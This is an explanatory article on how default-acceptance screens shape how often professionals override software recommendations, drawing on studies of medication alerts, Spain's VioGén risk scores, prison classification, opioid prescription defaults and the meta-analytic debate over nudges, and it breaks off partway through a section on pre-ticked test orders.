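# Default-acceptance interfaces and how often people override software recommendations

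## Recommendations, defaults and what an override rate counts

Decision-support software recommends an action and leaves a person to accept or reject it. Doctors use it to choose drug doses, police officers to estimate how much danger a victim of violence faces, and prison staff to decide how closely to guard a new inmate. Ordinary computer users have recently begun to make similar decisions, because AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) stop to ask for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as blurring the line between user and overseer.

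An override is a person's decision to reject, change or cancel something the software has recommended or started. Many organisations count overrides, and the count is sometimes very low. People disagree about what a low count means, partly because the design of the screen affects the count. On a default-acceptance interface, accepting a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting it.

### One recommendation on five screens

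Suppose a hospital doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The patient's body clears the drug slowly, so the usual 500 mg may be too much. The software recommends 250 mg, based on the latest blood test. The hospital could present that recommendation in at least five ways.

| Design | What the screen shows | To give 250 mg | To give another dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | An empty dose box, with the recommendation beside it | Type 250 and sign | Type another number and sign |
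| Opt-in | A box containing the usual 500 mg, and a tick-box for the recommended dose | Tick the box and sign | Sign for 500 mg, or type another number and sign |
| Opt-out | A notice that the pharmacy will receive an order for 250 mg at noon | Do nothing | Cancel before noon and write a new order |
| Pre-filling | A dose box that already contains 250 mg | Sign | Delete the number, type another and sign |
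| One-click approval | A button marked "Approve 250 mg" and a link to the full order form | Click once | Open the form, fill it in and sign |

The default is the outcome that follows if the person does nothing or only confirms. Under opt-out, 250 mg is the default because the order goes ahead unless someone stops it. With a pre-filled box or an approval button, no order goes out if the doctor does nothing, but 250 mg is still the default because it is what she gets if she only confirms. Under opt-in, the recommended dose goes out only if someone asks for it, so the default is the usual 500 mg. Active choice has no default because the doctor has to pick a dose to continue.

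The default effect is how much making an option the default changes how often people choose it. Suppose software recommends 250 mg, and 70 in 100 doctors type that dose into an empty box, while 85 in 100 leave it there when the software has filled it in. The default effect is 15 percentage points. Overrides fall from 30 in 100 to 15 in 100, even though the recommendation is no better.

Friction is the extra time, clicks, writing or permission needed to reject a recommendation rather than accept it. Defaults often come with friction, but a designer can use either alone. For example, a pre-filled box that the doctor can overtype in two seconds is a default with almost no friction, while an empty box that requires a written explanation for any number except 250 creates a good deal of friction without a default.

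### What goes into the rate

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that a person could have overridden. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count in the denominator.

Suppose that software on a hospital ward made 200 dose recommendations in one week, and doctors could change any of them but changed only 8. According to the log, they opened 80 of the recommendations to look at the blood test and the calculation, and approved the other 120 straight from a list. As an exercise, the ward had asked doctors to write down their own choice of dose before opening a recommendation. In 16 of the 80 cases, the doctor's dose differed from the software's, and all 8 overrides were among those 16.

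- Of all recommendations, doctors overrode 8 in 200, or 4%.
- Of those they opened, they overrode 8 in 80, or 10%.
- Of those that differed from their own view, they overrode 8 in 16, or 50%.

Only the 4% is the override rate as defined above. A hospital manager could truthfully publish any of the three figures, but each would give a different impression of the ward. The override rate could be 4% because doctors nearly always think the software is right. The 50% is how often doctors accepted the software's recommendation when they disagreed with it.

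Even the 50% is uncertain, because nobody knows what the doctors would have prescribed in the 120 cases they never opened. If they would have disagreed with one in five of those too, there would be another 24 disagreements, and the share that ended in an override would drop to 8 in 40, or 20%. That figure is probably too low, since doctors tend to open the cases that look odd. Giving way also isn't always a failure. A doctor who opens the recommendation, finds a blood test she had not seen and changes her mind is using the software as intended.

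The denominator of a published figure can easily change from one mention to the next. Spanish police use a program called VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, cites a 2014 study as finding that the score is left unaltered in 95% of cases. A page later, it gives the figure as 95% of police officers. If every officer handled twenty cases and changed the score in one of them, 95% of scores would stand, but every officer would have overridden the program. The version about scores seems to be right, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also reports the 2014 result as a share of cases.

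The numerator of an override rate also depends on which changes are counted. American prisons score new inmates to set their custody level, and staff can then depart from the score. In a 2003 brief for the National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, James Austin of George Washington University separated discretionary overrides, in which trained staff use their own judgement, from non-discretionary ones, in which agency policy requires the change. For instance, a rule may keep certain prisoners out of minimum security. A prison that counts both types together can report many overrides even if its staff never question a score.

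Some responses are hard to classify. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a person with diabetes whose device recommends insulin doses. The person can accept the dose, replace it with a manual one, adjust a temporary target, check the sensor with a fingerstick test, or switch the automation off. The manual dose is clearly an override and the fingerstick test is not, though the test may well be the most careful response. Switching off is harder to classify because it ends the recommendations, which removes the user from both the numerator and the denominator of the override rate. If the people who switch off are the ones who used to override most, the rate falls when they leave.

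### The medical sense of "override"

Much of the research on overrides concerns hospital alerts. A doctor writes an order, a warning appears about an allergy or a clash with another drug, and the doctor dismisses it. Medical researchers call the dismissal an override. It fits the definition above, since the doctor is rejecting the software's advice, but the default is different because her own order is already on the screen, and dismissing the warning is often the quickest way to continue. Override rates are therefore much higher than for police or prison software. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that physicians in one emergency department overrode 65,616 of 102,887 medication alerts, or about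 64%. Because the defaults differ, comparing that figure with the 5% of VioGén scores that officers change doesn't show that doctors are more independent-minded.

In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. But 40 of the 584 prescribers set off nearly half of the warnings and overrode 90.5% of theirs, while the other 544 averaged 70%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on those 40 prescribers. It also depends on how an override is defined. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians obeyed an alert and then prescribed the same thing again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A log that included only the first click would record those cases as acceptances.

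### Good news or rubber-stamping

Organisations have a reasonable case for treating a low override rate as a good sign. Recommendation software is often meant to make decisions more consistent, and every override lets individual judgement back in. If staff override constantly, either the software is poor or the staff are not using it. The Texas Commission on Jail Standards' *Monthly Classification Audit Log* (2019) reflects this view. An auditor marks the override rate as acceptable if it is under 15% of the jail's population. The form sets no lower limit, so a jail with no overrides passes. Austin's brief instead recommended discretionary overrides for 5% to 15% of classified prisoners, so a rate of zero would be a reason to investigate.

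Evidence also suggests that many overrides make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* compared judges with an algorithm whose recommendations they could reject. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges made override decisions that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, seemingly because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. If a court reduced overrides by all its judges, it would prevent this group's corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes.

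Critics interpret the same low override rates as rubber-stamping, meaning approval without examination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats rubber-stamping as the usual result when human reviewers receive cases too fast. Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, complains in its blog post *Human in the Loop* that organisations often report low override rates as proof of a good model. It suggests reading the rate together with how long each review took, and considers very few overrides combined with very short reviews the strongest sign that the check has stopped working. This is a sensible warning sign, though experts also review easy cases quickly.

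The two views conflict over VioGén. Eticas takes the 95% figure to mean that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system", and cites another researcher's suggestion that officers question the score less when their workload rises. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, attributes the same acceptance rate to Spanish officials, who added that police are trained in when to overrule the program. A judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women, and the investigation found that VioGén had scored 55 of them at negligible or low risk. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

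Those deaths show that the scores can be disastrously wrong, but they do not settle why officers left the scores unchanged. The review looked only at women who had died, which is the right way to study failures but cannot show what share of low scores were mistaken. Interior Ministry figures in the 2024 investigation give a better idea of that share. About 8% of the women whom VioGén had placed at negligible risk reported further harm, as did 14% of those at low risk, though some women will have suffered harm without reporting it. Still, an officer who carefully examined every negligible score might have left most of them in place, just as an officer who examined none would have.

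A high override rate is not reassuring by itself either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check how often reviewers reject or correct a model's output, but warns that frequent correction does not necessarily mean good oversight and that someone has to read the cases.

### Three readings of a low rate

People may seldom override a recommendation because they agree with it, meaning that they would have chosen the recommended option even if it had not been the default. A doctor who had 500 mg in mind still agrees in this sense if she reads "250 mg" beside an empty box, finds it persuasive and types it in. The comparison is with the same advice shown without a default, not with no advice at all. Agreement can also be a mark of skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study of facial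 recognition in which the algorithms' answers most closely matched those of the people who scored highest on tests of telling faces apart. An agency that hired only such people to check its matches might well see its override rate fall.

A second explanation is friction. The doctor would prefer another dose, but the form takes four minutes and the difference seems too small to be worth it. Polish job centres may have worked partly like this between 2014 and 2019, when software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category and that many clerks left the decision to the computer. Yet 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation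 cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). This is only suggestive, because the clerks who complained may not be the ones who deferred, and staff could find the tool useless without thinking its categories were wrong.

The remaining possibility is deference to an implied endorsement, in which people infer that whoever set the default recommends it. Decision-support software already makes an open recommendation, so the default adds a second, implied one. When the doctor finds 250 mg in the box, she may suppose that the hospital's pharmacists have approved the dose and would want a good reason for changing it. She may be right, in which case deferring is reasonable. The danger is that people defer most when they are least able to judge. In the study behind Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people who monitored recommendations were less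 likely to adjust those with large errors than those with small ones. This is hard to reconcile with careful agreement, which should become less common as errors grow, but it does not prove deference, because the monitors may have failed to spot the errors.

Agreement, friction and deference can all lead doctors on the same ward to accept recommendations in the same week, and the log records each as the same click. The hospital can help tell them apart by changing the screen. If doctors agree with the software, emptying the pre-filled box should leave the override rate about the same. If friction is holding them back, the rate should rise once rejecting takes no longer than accepting. If they are deferring to what they see as an endorsement, the rate should rise when they learn that the pre-filled number is a factory setting no pharmacist reviewed, even though accepting and rejecting take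 the same clicks as before.

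## Why people leave a default in place

Most research on default effects concerns people who choose for themselves, such as whether to join a pension plan or become an organ donor. Researchers have proposed four main causes of these effects, and *Default pull*, an experimental paper on how defaults shape preferences, lists much the same ones. Changing a default takes effort, which people avoid or postpone. They may take the default as advice, or treat it as something they already have and would lose by changing it. Some never notice that they have a choice.

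When conditions change, the default effect should change in different ways depending on its cause. The table shows the change expected if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Switching becomes cheaper | People distrust whoever set the default | The stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and delay | Shrinks | No change | Shrinks, unless the choice also becomes harder to think through |
| Implied endorsement | No change | Shrinks, and may reverse | Uncertain, because people may want advice more or may check it more |
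| Reference point | Little change | Little change | Persists or grows, because there is more to lose |
| Inattention | No change among people who never notice the choice | No change, unless suspicion makes people look | Shrinks if people know what is at stake |

### Effort and delay

The best-known evidence comes from American 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that employees pay into from their wages. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees automatically, with the right to opt out, instead of waiting for them to sign up. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that fifteen months later, participation had risen by 48 percentage points among new hires and by 11 points across the company. The company-wide figure is lower because it includes people hired under the old rules.

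Delay helps explain why a sign-up form can matter so much to retirement saving. Many people have what economists call present bias, meaning that they give extra weight to costs and rewards that arrive today. Suppose an employee regards filling in the form as a $20 nuisance, loses $5 for every day she stays out of the plan, and counts anything that happens after today at 70% of its value. Waiting until tomorrow will cost her $5, which feels like $3.50, but the $20 chore will feel like only $14, so waiting seems to save her $6. She waits, and the next day she makes the same calculation. After five days she has lost $25, more than the form would have cost her. She would act at once only if each day's delay cost her more than about $8.57, whereas someone without present bias would act at once to avoid any daily loss.

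Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested the causes in a field experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, one of Afghanistan's largest private firms. They randomly assigned each employee a default contribution of either 5% or zero to a savings account linked to their salary. Employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to contribute. To get the same result with money alone, the employer would have had to add 50 cents to every dollar saved. After further interventions, the researchers attributed most of the effect to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

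A hospital can redesign a screen to let doctors reject a recommended dose with one click, but they still have to work out which dose would be better. If the override rate then stays the same, the doctors may agree with the software, or they may be avoiding the mental effort of choosing another dose. A test that removes only the extra clicks can therefore miss much of the effort involved in overriding a recommendation.

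### Implied endorsement

Madrian and Shea also found that many employees hired under automatic enrolment kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, although few earlier hires had picked that combination. They thought this was partly due to inertia and partly because employees took the default as investment advice. Enrolment figures alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because an employee who never gets round to changing the fund has the same record as one who trusts it.

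McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested directly whether a default conveys advice from the person who set it. Some participants played a policymaker choosing the default for organ donation. Those who were willing to donate, and who thought other people should, were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants saw which default a policymaker had chosen and had to guess that person's views. They inferred that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate. People's opinions therefore influence the defaults they set, and others can infer those opinions from the defaults.

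In a later paper, *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue that following a default can be a rational response to this information rather than a mistake. Whether it is rational depends on who set the default and why. For instance, a doctor who suspects that the hospital chose 250 mg to save money has reason to check the order more carefully than if the box had been empty.

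Some defaults also carry more information than others. A company may leave its staff out of a pension without ever having considered enrolling them, but it enrols them only if somebody decides to. Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, reports that people stick to defaults more under automatic enrolment than under non-enrolment, and attributes the difference to what enrolment signals. By the same logic, a dose calculated for one patient should carry more weight than a number that has been in the form since the hospital bought the software.

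### The default as a reference point

People generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and a default can determine which features of a choice they count as losses. The doctor from the previous section is choosing between 250 mg, which is safer for the patient's kidneys, and 500 mg, which is stronger against the infection. Suppose she values the extra safety at 10 points and the extra strength at 12. If the box is empty, she chooses 500 mg. If the box already contains 250 mg and she counts losses double, changing to 500 mg gains 12 points for strength, but the loss of safety counts as 20, so she leaves the dose alone. If the box had contained 500 mg, she would have left that alone too, because gaining the extra safety would have counted as 10 points and losing the extra strength as 24.

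By 2011 researchers had shown experimentally that effort and implied endorsement contribute to default effects, but had paid much less attention to reference points. Dinner and colleagues ran three experiments on reference points for *Partitioning default effects* (2011) and concluded that they can play a major role. They proposed that a person who starts from an option tends to ask herself first why she might keep it, and that her answers help to form her preference. If this is right, making the alternative easier to click should barely change a doctor's choice of dose, but asking the doctor to consider the case for another dose first might change it considerably.

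This cause makes asking people an unreliable way to measure agreement. The doctor who kept 250 mg could sincerely say that she preferred it and give good reasons. She still wouldn't count as agreeing in the sense defined earlier, because she would have typed 500 if the box had been empty.

### Inattention

Under an opt-out rule, some people do nothing because they don't know they can opt out. Organ donation is a clear example. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compared consent rates in European countries. Rates ran from 4.25% to 27.5% in four countries where people had to sign up as donors, and from 85.9% to 99.98% in seven that presumed consent unless people objected. The opt-out figures include everyone who never thought about the subject, so they don't measure how many people had agreed to donate. Consent rates also differ from donation rates, and the review *Does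 changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate.

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which the question appeared on screen, so nobody could overlook it. One group had to opt in to being donors, another had to opt out, and a third had to choose with no default. Consent was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The 40-point gap between opt-in and opt-out shows that a default can have a large effect even on people who have seen the question. The sample was small, though, as noted in a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, *In the Literature* (2005).

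When nothing was filled in for them, 79% of people consented to be donors. Under the opt-out default, 82% accepted and 18% refused, so nearly all the acceptance looks like agreement rather than going along with the form. The opt-in default was the one that moved people away from what they would otherwise have chosen. A default can have a very low override rate mainly because most people would have chosen that option anyway.

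Lack of time has a similar effect to lack of attention. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) pooled four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, with four pilot studies. Making the desired behaviour the default helped more when people had to decide quickly, and helped little or not at all when they had longer. Short deadlines could also strengthen any of the other causes, since a hurried person has less time to compare options and more reason to accept advice.

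*Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, a European Commission meta-analysis of 23 publications, found that telling people about a nudge slightly strengthened its effect on behaviour, if it changed the effect at all. The studies covered nudges in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. If defaults worked mainly because people didn't notice them, disclosure should weaken them. But telling people that someone set a default on purpose may also strengthen the implied endorsement, so the result doesn't show that inattention is harmless.

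### How big the effect is on average

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers say this means about 27% more people choose the preselected option when there are two options. They seem to mean percentage points, since in an evenly divided group a d of 0.68 is roughly the difference between 37% and 63%. A differently organised meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 estimates and with an interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

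The variation in default effects is as important as the average. White and colleagues point out that 98% of the variation in the 2019 meta-analysis came from differences between studies that chance can't explain, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. A default may therefore have a large effect on one form and none on another.

Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the averages. Journals prefer positive results, so studies in which a nudge failed may never appear. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and found an average effect size of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62. But the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is a typical sign that studies of failed nudges went unpublished. The team calculated that moderate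 publication bias would reduce the overall average to 0.31 and that severe bias would bring it close to zero, though they doubted that the bias was severe.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed data from Mertens and colleagues with a method that combines several corrections for publication bias and gives most weight to those that fit best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The paper did not disprove default effects, though its title has led some readers to think it did. It gave no separate figure for defaults, which Mertens and colleagues group with changes to the range of options and the effort they require as "structure nudges". For that group, the corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise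 estimate from each study, the group's average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

In a second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception to the title's claim for defaults, relying on the 2019 meta-analysis rather than a corrected estimate of their own. The exception may well be right, but it came from researchers who had already worked on defaults. Goldstein, of the organ-donation study, co-wrote the reply, and Johnson had co-written the meta-analysis.

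Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) observes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so placing its centre near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. The true effects might instead be lopsided, with many close to zero, some large and few negative, and the data don't show which is true. Without assuming a bell curve, Replication Index estimated an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a good objection to the claim that nudges do nothing, but the estimate leaves out nudges that backfired, so it can't predict the effect of a new nudge.

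Larger syntheses haven't settled the matter either. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, but they included financial incentives and skills training as well as nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses with an average effect of 0.27, which one correction left almost unchanged and another reduced to 0.004. Structure nudges had the highest average effect in that synthesis, at 0.40, though the difference from other nudges could have been due to chance.

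*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points in trials by two government "nudge units", which apply behavioural research to public services, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. Sceptics often cite the nudge units' trials, but the researchers who compared the two groups left out changes of default, so the comparison doesn't show whether default effects shrink in the same way.

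Data Colada, a blog on research methods, rejects averaging the effects of nudges that differ so much. For defaults, this seems the most useful position. The Afghan experiment randomly assigned 949 employees and found a 40-point difference, and doubts about the average nudge don't make that result less credible. But neither the Afghan figure nor any average shows how many of a hospital's doctors would enter a different dose if the box started empty.

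### Professionals who decide for others

Hospitals have tested defaults on doctors directly by changing their order forms, but most research on why people keep defaults has studied ordinary people, such as pension savers and organ donors, who usually decide once and for themselves. Some of its findings probably don't apply to doctors or police officers, who are trained for their decisions and make them many times a day for someone else.

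Delay keeps a default in place only in some designs. An employee can ignore a pension form for years, but a doctor who sees a pre-filled dose has to sign an order before the patient gets any drug. Present bias should matter more when an order goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it, because she can then put off the decision until it is too late.

Suppose an officer reviews 90 cases a day, and rejecting a score takes 40 seconds longer than accepting it. If he rejects one case in ten, he spends six extra minutes a day, which he could probably spare. If he also spends 40 seconds on every case deciding whether he agrees, that adds an hour. The mental effort that Blumenstock and colleagues found in savers may therefore be a bigger obstacle for professionals than the form itself. Experience should reduce this effort, since an expert can often see quickly that a recommendation is right.

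Defaults also differ in who benefits from changing them. A saver who makes the effort benefits herself, while a doctor makes it for her patient. Higher stakes for the patient will therefore weaken the default only to the extent that the doctor cares about them or has to answer for the result. Having to answer for the result can also make her more likely to accept the default. If she changes the hospital's recommended dose and the patient is harmed, she will have to explain why, but if she accepts it she can share the blame. The pension and organ-donation studies can't show how strong this motive is, because their participants had nobody to answer to.

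The effect of time pressure reported in *The Limits of Defaults* is likely to carry over to trained staff. If it does, staff using the same screen could override fewer recommendations on a busy shift than on a quiet one, even if the recommendations are equally good.

People who face defaults repeatedly, unlike those in the pension studies, can learn whether to trust them. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, examined this with 306 online participants, who each made 40 choices among three shapes. Each shape had a price, and participants earned the area of the shape they chose minus its price. One shape was preselected, and it was usually the best choice for some participants but rarely the best for others. After every choice, participants saw what all three shapes would have paid.

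The computer preselected a shape at random in 12 test rounds mixed in among the 40. People kept the default more often in these rounds if it had been right more often before. On the fitted line, they would keep it about 28% of the time if it had never been right and about 44% of the time if it had always been right. A default that had been right a third of the time, no better than chance, had no effect on average.

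The result supports the view that people seldom override good software because they have learned that it is good. The drawback is that participants kept trusting the default in rounds where it gave no useful information. They also received full feedback within seconds, which made learning unusually easy. A police officer who accepts a low risk score and hears nothing more about the case can't tell whether the score was right or the victim didn't report what happened next.

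## Pre-filled values in medical orders and AI drafts

Electronic health records make it fairly easy to study how defaults affect professionals. A hospital can change a pre-filled number for all its doctors on the same day and then count what they order.

### What happens on the screen

In 2015 two emergency departments in Philadelphia adopted new medical record software. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software handles orders for opioids, which are strong painkillers, for patients going home. When the doctor types the order, a list appears with the default of 10 tablets first and 20 tablets second. Selecting the second takes no more effort than accepting the default. For any other number, the doctor edits one of the two orders or opens a database search, which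 offers 28 tablets and ways to enter a number by hand.

If a prescriber accepts a pre-filled order for 10 tablets, the record shows a prescription for 10, whatever her reason. Readers of the record can't tell from the quantity alone whether she overrode the default. A prescription for 20 would be an override on this screen, but an acceptance in a hospital that pre-filled 20.

Lists of pre-ticked tests work in much the same way. The doctor accepts the defaults by signing the list unchanged, or overrides them by changing individual boxes. Drafted text is harder to classify because she can keep one sentence, delete the next and add a third, so the log has to record how much she changed rather than a yes or no.

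### Opioid quantities

American hospitals have tried to reduce opioid prescriptions because patients who receive more tablets at first are more likely to keep taking them, and because other people may misuse the leftovers. Before the new software, doctors in the two Philadelphia departments had to type the number of tablets, and 20.6% of prescriptions were for exactly 10. When the software set 10 tablets as the default, that share rose to 43.3%.

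However, the average number of tablets did not change. Delgado and colleagues found that doctors who would have prescribed fewer tablets moved to the default, as did doctors who would have prescribed more. The share of prescriptions for 11 to 19 tablets fell from 33.5% to 20.1%, but the share for fewer than 10 also fell, from 20.4% to 15.4%. The share for more than 20 rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. Half of these were for 28 tablets, the number in the database search, so some doctors apparently accepted that default instead.

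Both departments got the default as part of a new record system, so other features of the software could have contributed to the change. But they switched at different times, and for four weeks only one had the default. The share of 10-tablet prescriptions rose by 27.8 percentage points more in that department than in the other, which makes a general trend in prescribing an unlikely explanation.

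Removing a default measures agreement more directly. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) studied an emergency department in Wisconsin that stopped pre-filling the quantity on prescriptions with 20 tablets and did not tell its doctors. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 fell from 50.0% to 22.8%, and the share for fewer than 20 rose from 42.9% to 68.4%. If doctors would have chosen 20 anyway for 22.8% of prescriptions, they agreed with the default in slightly under half of the cases where they had accepted it.

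A doctor who has seen "20" in the box for a year may go on typing it after the box is emptied. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found signs of this habit in 2,468 prescriptions from a Memphis emergency department. After the department removed a 20-tablet default in 2018, the average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets to 15.35. Senior surgeons cut theirs by about 5 tablets, but surgical residents, who are doctors still in training, barely changed theirs. Because both groups would have been treating similar patients, the researchers suspect that the old default had shaped the residents' idea of a normal prescription. If they are right, doctors who trained with the default will look as though they agreed with it all along when it is removed.

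Removing a default quantity can raise or lower the amount doctors prescribe, depending on how the default compares with their usual choice. Delgado and colleagues cite a hospital where prescribed quantities rose after it removed a default of 15 tablets.

HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) describes a randomised study by Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues in two Californian emergency departments, which had been pre-filling 12 or 20 tablets. Over five four-week periods, the researchers randomly set the default for each opioid to 5, 10 or 15 tablets or left it blank, without telling the 104 prescribing clinicians. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed. At that rate, raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about two tablets to the average prescription. After adjustment for other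 factors, the figure fell to 0.08, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

An average of 0.19 could mean that every doctor moves about a fifth of the way towards the default, or that about a fifth of them accept it outright and the rest ignore it. The second seems closer to the truth, given how many prescriptions in Philadelphia and Wisconsin matched the default exactly. In that case, most of Montoy's doctors chose their own numbers regardless of the default.

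Much of the other research compares prescribing before and after a change in the default, during years when American doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids anyway. To account for that trend, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments in a New York health system to switch to a 10-tablet default or keep their existing settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites that switched and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the others. After adjustment, the new default accounted for 7.6 percentage points, about half the effect that a before-and-after comparison would have shown.

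To check whether patients had received too little, the trial also tracked repeat prescriptions, clinic visits and hospital admissions over the next 30 days. None increased significantly, which suggests that many of the tablets doctors stopped prescribing were unnecessary. But in an exploratory analysis, patients on the most tightly controlled opioids fared worse under the new default than patients on other opioids, with a relative increase of 4.8 points in repeat prescriptions and 1.7 points in emergency visits. A single default number of tablets may have been too low for some patients.

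Most of these hospitals changed the default without announcing it. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cut in the default in San Francisco, from 20 tablets to 12, that was announced in emails and staff meetings. The average prescription still fell from 14 tablets to 12. This fits the earlier finding that disclosure doesn't weaken nudges, but the study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the new default from that of the announcement, which may have persuaded some staff by itself.

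### Generic drugs and longer prescriptions

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has tried two ways of making generic drugs the default. In the earlier one, a doctor who searched for a brand-name drug saw only the generic equivalents unless she asked for the full list. According to *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a literature review, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers and 4 for statins. The 2.1-point rise for a group of stomach drugs could have been due to chance.

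The later version had a much larger effect. If the drug a doctor chose had a generic version, the software ordered the generic unless she ticked a box labelled "dispense as written". In a study led by Mitesh Patel, generic prescribing rose immediately from 75% to 98%, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported. Penn Medicine says the increase was still there two and a half years later.

Friction is a poor explanation for this result, since a doctor could restore the brand with a single tick. Many doctors who had been ordering brands probably had no preference for them and were using the name they remembered. They count as default-followers because the default changed what their patients received, but they gave up nothing they wanted. A generic contains the same active drug at a lower price, so this default improves decisions because people leave it in place.

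In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025) examined what happened when the same health system made 90 days the default supply for statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients with a longer supply have fewer chances to run out. The share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The adjusted increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to a thyroid drug whose default had not changed.

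Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients and people with low incomes were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterwards most of these gaps closed, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white patients shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 6.9. Doctors still chose 30 days in about 8% of cases, presumably for medical reasons or because the patient asked. They were no more likely than before to change the type or strength of the statin within three months. The study did not measure whether patients took more of their pills, but nothing in it suggests that doctors later regretted accepting the longer supply.

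Designs that only rearrange the options may be weaker than the generic-drug default, because clinicians still have to choose the recommended drug. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) describes six tools that, among other things, put recommended drugs at the top of a list and made guidelines more noticeable. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to a guideline on diabetes in older people improved by about 5 points, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

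### Tests that arrive already ticked

Hospitals often group the tests for a common situation into an order set, a form that lets a doctor request them together. In *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013) asked clinicians to complete admission orders for six fictitious children using three versions of a form. One had no tests already ticked, another had all of them ticked, and the third had only those that paediatric experts recommended ticked. TechNewsLit reports that 72 clinicians took part and that each version appeared with two of the six cases.

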